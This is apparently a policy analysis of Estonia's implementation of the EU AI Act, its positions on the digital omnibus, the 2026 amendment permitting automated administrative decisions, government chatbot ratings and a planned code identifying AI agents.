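The lack of domestic authorities also affects companies. An Estonian laboratory needs approval from a notifying authority to certify AI systems under the Act. Developers can use certifiers in other member states, but no Estonian authority can tell them how it will interpret the rules, so an exporter may get its first answer from a Finnish or Lithuanian regulator.

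Estonia also lacks the competent authority it needs to meet the sandbox requirement. Under the Act, this authority has to set up the sandbox, agree a plan with each developer and supervise the tests. A developer that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines for breaches of the Act during the tests. Estonia's existing data sandbox for public bodies does not offer this protection. Any other AI testbed would also need a competent authority's supervision to meet the requirement. Lithuania had already launched sandbox pilots by June 2026.

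In 2025, Pakosta asked for small firms to be guaranteed access to sandboxes, so putting this part of the Act into effect would serve her own aims.

### How Estonia formed its position on the omnibus

The Commission published the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity. The ministry invited comments by 19 December. The Baltic Times' *Ministry calls for feedback on EU digital omnibus* (2025) quotes Pakosta calling the existing rules "fragmented" and hard for businesses and individuals to understand.

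A month was a short time to review a package of this size. The reply from the IT association ITL, *Arvamus EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamispaketi kohta* (2025), supported the aim of simplifying the rules but offered only preliminary views because a thorough analysis needed more time. The American technology company Meta also sent the ministry its own list of amendments, *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025).

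The Government Office (Riigikantselei) set out the government's positions in a 2026 letter to the Riigikogu, *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)*. The government supports less paperwork in general, but it asks the Commission for thorough impact assessments and rejects several of its ideas.

### Later dates, but fixed ones

Before the amendment, the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. *Tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett* (2025), the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, made the starting date depend on the Commission confirming that standards and guidance were available. The duties would apply six months after that confirmation for uses such as recruitment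 and twelve months after it for products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Estonia supported the delay but opposed a deadline that could move. It argued that companies and public bodies need enough time to adapt to the standards once they exist, and that they can plan only if they know the deadline. It also wanted the EU to settle this question before the slower arguments about data law. That was sensible, because an amendment that arrived after August 2026 would have left companies briefly subject to duties they expected to disappear.

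The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament also favoured fixed dates, and chose the Commission's two final dates as the deadlines: 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament adopted its position on the AI proposal on 16 June 2026, in a form the Council was expected to approve (Council of the EU, 2026). Many countries wanted fixed dates, so the result is weak evidence of Estonia's own influence.

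The later dates give Estonia more time before its authorities face their largest task, but they do not excuse the missed deadline for naming those authorities. Estonia's February positions do not mention the amendment's new ban on "nudification" apps.

### Who supervises, and who gets relief

The Commission wanted its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to also take over supervision of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Estonia accepted a larger role for the office only for cross-border and systemic risks that one country cannot handle alone. It did not want the office to duplicate or obstruct national supervision where a state has the competence and a reasonable chance to supervise the systems itself.

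There is a good argument for letting national supervisors keep their powers, because a national authority is easier for a local complainant to reach and knows the country's language and institutions. But Estonia defended those powers five days before its inspectorate confirmed that the country had no implementing act. A small state with few specialists might also gain more than most from handing difficult cases to Brussels.

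Estonia was open to a sandbox at the AI Office on similar terms, if it added something that national sandboxes lack, such as tests of cross-border systems. It also supported a plan to make fundamental rights bodies and market surveillance authorities work together, so that companies would not have to submit the same documents twice. Its condition was that the rights bodies keep their own powers to investigate. The plan can only work in a country that has a market surveillance authority.

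Estonia simply agreed with the Commission's proposed relief for companies. The AI Act already has lighter requirements for small and medium-sized firms, including simpler technical documentation, and the proposal extended some of these to small mid-caps. Those companies have outgrown the usual definition but have fewer than 750 employees, a size that is large by Estonian standards.

### Sensitive data and the training of AI

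A developer checking whether a recruitment system disadvantages an ethnic minority may need to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR strictly limits the use of such data. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed to extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

Estonia was willing to let developers use sensitive data to detect bias, on certain conditions. They would have to protect people's privacy and justify their need for the data, and could not treat its use as permitted by default. They would also need a legal basis, separate from the new provision, for processing the data. These conditions would still allow developers to test for discrimination, but would make it harder to use bias detection as a pretext for collecting sensitive data.

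Estonia objected more strongly to the other proposal, in which the Commission wanted the GDPR to state that developers may rely on "legitimate interests" to process personal data for AI. This is one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and it lets an organisation use data without consent if its interests outweigh the effect on the people concerned. But public authorities cannot use this basis when they carry out their tasks. If the law named it as the basis for AI, the legal position of a tax board or hospital that wanted to train a model could become less certain.

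The government therefore insisted that developers be able to use any of the GDPR's legal bases, and gave the public sector's need to train AI as an example. It also wanted the GDPR to stay technology-neutral, with no special rules for AI. Estonia argued that developing a system and operating it are different activities, so each needs its own legal basis.

The Estonian government also wanted the GDPR's definition of scientific research to cover technology development, including AI, and supported letting such research use sensitive data with suitable safeguards. The GDPR already treats research more flexibly. A broad definition could therefore give AI developers much of the freedom that a special AI clause would, which makes Estonia's position less neutral than it first appears. The effect would depend heavily on the safeguards, which Estonia wanted the law to spell out without making them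 too restrictive.

The government defended existing rights on other points. It opposed a plan to limit people's requests for their own data to data protection purposes, which could have stopped an employee from using such a request in a pay dispute. It also opposed requiring only high-risk data breaches to be reported. However, it wanted data protection authorities to be able to set aside low-priority complaints, which would save the inspectorate work but leave some people without an answer. Parliament's vote in June 2026 covered only the AI proposal, so it did not settle these GDPR questions.

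## What rules govern AI in Estonia's public administration?

The most important national rule is an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act that the Riigikogu passed on 17 June 2026, after the justice ministry had spent six years and two bills on the change. Under the text that the Riigikogu's constitutional committee approved two weeks earlier, a computer may issue a binding decision about a person without an official deciding the case. If the decision involves discretion, a more specific law must allow it to be automated.

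### The 2020 document and the first bill

In its AI strategy for 2019–2021, the government told the Ministry of Justice to draft the legal changes that the use of AI required. By 2019, the legislature had already authorised automated decisions in tax administration, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, according to Pilving and Mikiver's article for the Estonian courts' yearbook. The article also mentions a plan to bring a bill to the Riigikogu by June 2020. In August 2020, the ministry was still at the stage before a bill, with a legislative intent document (Justiitsministeerium, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus*, 2020).

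The document covers "algorithmic systems", a broader category than AI. The ministry used "kratt" for software that learns and changes its own parameters. Older systems in public administration follow parameters set by people, but they too can wrongly deny someone a benefit, so the ministry included both. This avoids having to decide whether a given program counts as AI.

Its examples of harm came from abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and its error rate later turned out to be 10–15%. In Spain, 500,000 people missed out on an electricity subsidy after an algorithm decided their cases, which led to a court dispute over publishing its code. A school operator in Houston, Texas, used an algorithm when dismissing teachers but could not explain in court how it worked, and said the technology was outside its control.

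The Estonian constitution allows the state to exercise power only on the basis of law. The ministry accepted that a computer could exercise that power if it applied the law exactly every time, but turning the law into an algorithm is difficult because laws contain broad aims, such as improving the living environment, and broad terms, such as "danger" and "overriding public interest". Legislators leave some of this wording open on purpose, for flexibility. For instance, someone has to judge whether a new tax scheme that legislators did not foresee is legitimate planning or abuse.

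The ministry concluded that the state had to write rules to guard against the risks, because it would be unfair to leave the people affected to protect themselves. A bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act (634 SE) reached the Riigikogu but lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2023.

### The second draft and its critics

In late 2025, the ministry sent out a new draft for comment. It would give public bodies general permission to automate decisions. Any body with the power to make a decision could choose whether an official or a computer program made it, even if the program used AI and the decision involved discretion.

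The ministry argued in the explanatory memorandum that software can exercise discretion if people have turned the considerations into rules beforehand. It gave the example of a system that could decide whether to charge interest on a late tax payment, based on how late the payment was and whether the taxpayer had been late before. A person would review the decision on request. The ministry added that officials also make mistakes and give poor reasons for their decisions, so a good algorithm could increase the share of lawful decisions and cut costs.

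Monika Mikiver and Paloma Krõõt Tupay, two lawyers at the University of Tartu, rejected this reasoning in Tartu Ülikool's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (6 February 2026). Mikiver had been a ministry adviser when she and Ivo Pilving wrote their yearbook article, which the ministry quoted at length in 2020. She and Tupay argued that weighing a case is different from applying rules or probabilities to it. An official has to connect the purpose of the law to one person's circumstances and can later explain why a particular fact was decisive, but often nobody can explain this when a learned model is used.

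They also considered review on request a weak safeguard, because the computer still makes the first judgment and the person has to understand the decision well enough to contest it. An error in a program also recurs in every similar case. A program can discriminate without using data on ethnicity, for example by relying on income or neighbourhood.

This argument is more convincing for learned models than for fixed rules. A program that charges interest after every second late payment is easier to trace than an official's intuition, although it may not account for a good reason for paying late. The draft treated learned models and fixed rules alike, which was a large part of the problem.

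The lawyers objected on constitutional grounds that a law has to be more precise the more it interferes with people's rights, while this draft let each agency decide how much to automate. Their main foreign example was SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague found that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people could not find out which risk indicators it used. In their letter, the lawyers also blamed SyRI for suicides and for children being taken from their families. Those harms mostly came from a separate affair, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but the ruling still supports the lawyers' legal point.

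EU law raised further problems. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A country can legislate exceptions if the law contains suitable safeguards. Tupay and Mikiver doubted that one general clause could provide such safeguards for everything from granting social benefits to suspending a business licence. They also criticised a provision allowing automated decisions based on sensitive data if the person consents, because someone who needs something from the state can rarely refuse freely.

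They also feared that agencies relying on the new Estonian law would overlook the AI Act, which requires human oversight and risk management for high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those requirements, so agencies have more time to comply, but they could still overlook the Act.

Some objections were more practical. The State Liability Act refers to damage caused by a natural person, so Pilving had suggested stating expressly that an information system's acts count as acts of the state. The draft came with no estimate of the cost of maintaining and securing the systems. Agencies would also choose their own technology without central coordination, which the lawyers considered a security risk if hostile states attacked the systems.

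### What the Riigikogu passed

The bill before the Riigikogu's constitutional committee (866 SE) was much stricter than the draft. It required a specific law before a computer could decide alone in a case involving discretion or an undefined legal concept (a term that needs interpretation). This was much closer to the Tartu lawyers' position, although it is unclear how much their letter influenced the change.

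The ministry then asked the committee to drop half of the restriction. Illimar Pärnamägi, head of the ministry's public law unit, said on 4 June that undefined concepts are open to interpretation, so the limit could block automation even where it would work. Six members voted for the ministry's amendment and one abstained, according to the Riigikogu (2026) minutes. The committee rejected a stricter proposal from Isamaa by six votes to one.

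| Version | Decision involving discretion | Decision that depends on an undefined concept |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of late 2025 | Computer may decide | Computer may decide |
| Bill before the committee | Only if a specific law allows it | Only if a specific law allows it |
| Isamaa's amendment | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Text approved on 4 June 2026 | Only if a specific law allows it | Computer may decide |

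Pärnamägi had a point, since even a word that seems simple may need interpretation. But in its own 2020 document, the ministry had given undefined concepts as a main reason why much of the law is hard to automate. Deciding whether a tax scheme is abusive takes judgment, even if the law then leaves the tax board no choice about what to do. The approved text relies on agencies to recognise which concepts a program can handle.

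The committee mostly discussed the e-seal, an electronic mark that shows which institution a document came from and that nobody has altered it. The Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, which Pilving chairs, wanted every automated decision to carry one, but the ministry considered the existing law sufficient. The ministry showed the committee a motor vehicle tax decision, which exists first as data in a register, including the amount and payment deadlines, and is valid in that form. The system creates and seals a separate file only when someone downloads the decision.

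The compromise requires an e-seal on automated decisions unless the law allows the agency to notify the person informally, which the law often does for favourable decisions. Erik Janson, who answered the committee's technical questions, warned that adding seals automatically could require considerable development work and said nobody had assessed the effect in detail.

None of the four amendments before the committee dealt with liability or the AI Act. The Riigikogu passed the bill by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions, at a sitting where it passed 28 acts. The committee had proposed 17 June for the vote, and *Postal Act Adopted by the Estonian Parliament Modernizes Postal Services* (2026), a notice from the postal company Omniva, gives that date for another act passed at that sitting. An act takes effect only after the president promulgates it and Riigi Teataja publishes it.

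### How a benefit decision would work

The single parent's child allowance is an example. At the same sitting, the Riigikogu raised it from 80 to 100 euros a month, starting on 1 September 2026. The law fixes the amount, so neither an official nor an automated system can choose to pay a mother 60 euros. If the registers show that she meets the conditions, the system can grant the allowance without further permission from parliament.

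Suppose the program refuses because a register contains an outdated entry about her family. Under the ministry's draft, an automated decision had to name the databases and information systems it was based on, which would help her find the mistake. The agency must also tell her that she can contact an official personally and be heard. The committee changed "or" to "and" in this provision to make clear that both applicants and other parties in a case have this right.

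If the official does not correct the decision, she can go to an administrative court. Another act from the same sitting raises the fees for appeals to these courts by 200% on average, according to the Riigikogu. People with little money can still get help. The act also allows judges to decide clear-cut cases without a hearing. For a dispute over 100 euros a month, being able to contact an official is therefore likely to matter more than the right to sue.

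If the law let municipal officials decide whether to pay emergency support and how much, a program could not decide an application alone unless a specific law allowed it. The program could still gather the documents and draft a decision for an official to approve. How much protection this offers would depend on whether the official actually examined the draft.

### Considering AI before drafting a law

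Because discretion needs specific permission, someone has to notice early enough that a planned public service will need that permission. In early 2026, the government proposed a change to its drafting rules that could help. Officials writing a legislative intent document would have to consider whether automation or AI could solve the problem (Lehtmets, 2026, *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process*). As of 12 March 2026, the proposal was in public consultation, and the government planned for it to take effect on 1 May.

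Officials are only required to analyse the option of using AI, and may conclude that it would not help. If a bill requires a new IT system, its explanatory memorandum would also have to discuss whether the system could use AI. Effects on "digital society" would become a separate category of impact assessment, alongside social, economic and environmental effects.

Lehtmets considers this more effective than another AI strategy because it changes a procedure that officials have to follow. Officials would also face the question before anyone has drafted the law, when plans are still easy to change. But the drafters deliberately did not prescribe how to do the analysis, and they admitted that the proposal would increase officials' workload and that its results were hard to predict. They planned guidance and training, without which many ministries would probably just write a standard paragraph,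 since the official drafting a pensions law may have little idea what current AI can do.

The Riigikogu has also passed the legal basis for Sätla, a shared database in which ministries will prepare and process bills. The government expects it to save officials 1,855 working days a year on technical work and to allow further automation. Sätla could offset some of the extra work, but not soon. The director of the Riigikogu's office told the committee that the system still needed funding and development.

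### Advice on chatbots

The new rules on automated decisions do not cover most everyday use of AI in government, such as asking a chatbot to summarise a report or improve a letter, because it involves no formal decision. Most public bodies in the National Audit Office's survey had no internal rules for ready-made AI tools, so the ministry's advice may be the only guidance their staff have.

In November 2026 the ministry rated the most popular AI applications and warned institutions, companies and residents never to use three of them. ChatGPT, Claude and the ministry's own programme, Bürokratt, received a yellow mark, meaning that people should use them with caution, Деловые ведомости reported on 24 November.

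A yellow mark is still hard to act on without further instructions. The obvious danger with ChatGPT is that an official pastes in confidential data, while with Bürokratt it may be that a member of the public relies on a wrong answer because it came from the state. These risks call for different precautions, so an agency needs to know why a tool was marked yellow.

### A code for AI agents

People can also use AI to deal with the state. The ministry reminded the constitutional committee in June that an Estonian digital signature requires a person to enter a PIN. If that person gives the PIN to an AI agent, a public body may be unable to tell which of them signed. According to Деловые ведомости, the agent code bill, which the cabinet approved in November 2026, is meant to separate a person's own actions from an agent's, while keeping the agent under control and linked to a specific person.

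Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt. One good argument for the critics' side is that a code identifies only agents that use it. An agent that logs in with its owner's credentials would look the same as before, so the scheme would need to give people a reason to register, such as access to services that reject unregistered software. Linking an agent to a person makes it easier to trace a mistake to someone, but it does not settle whether that person should be liable if the agent misunderstood an instruction.

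The code could also affect the new rules on automated decisions. If an agent submits an application and an agency's program decides it, a human might never see the case. The right to speak to an official would then help only if the notice reached the applicant, not just the agent.

Eesti.ai, whose board backed the code, is also the name of the government's AI development programme. The 2026 supplementary budget directs €10.98 million to its projects, which include making the public sector more efficient. The code needs a change in the law. After cabinet approval, the Riigikogu has to pass the bill in three readings.
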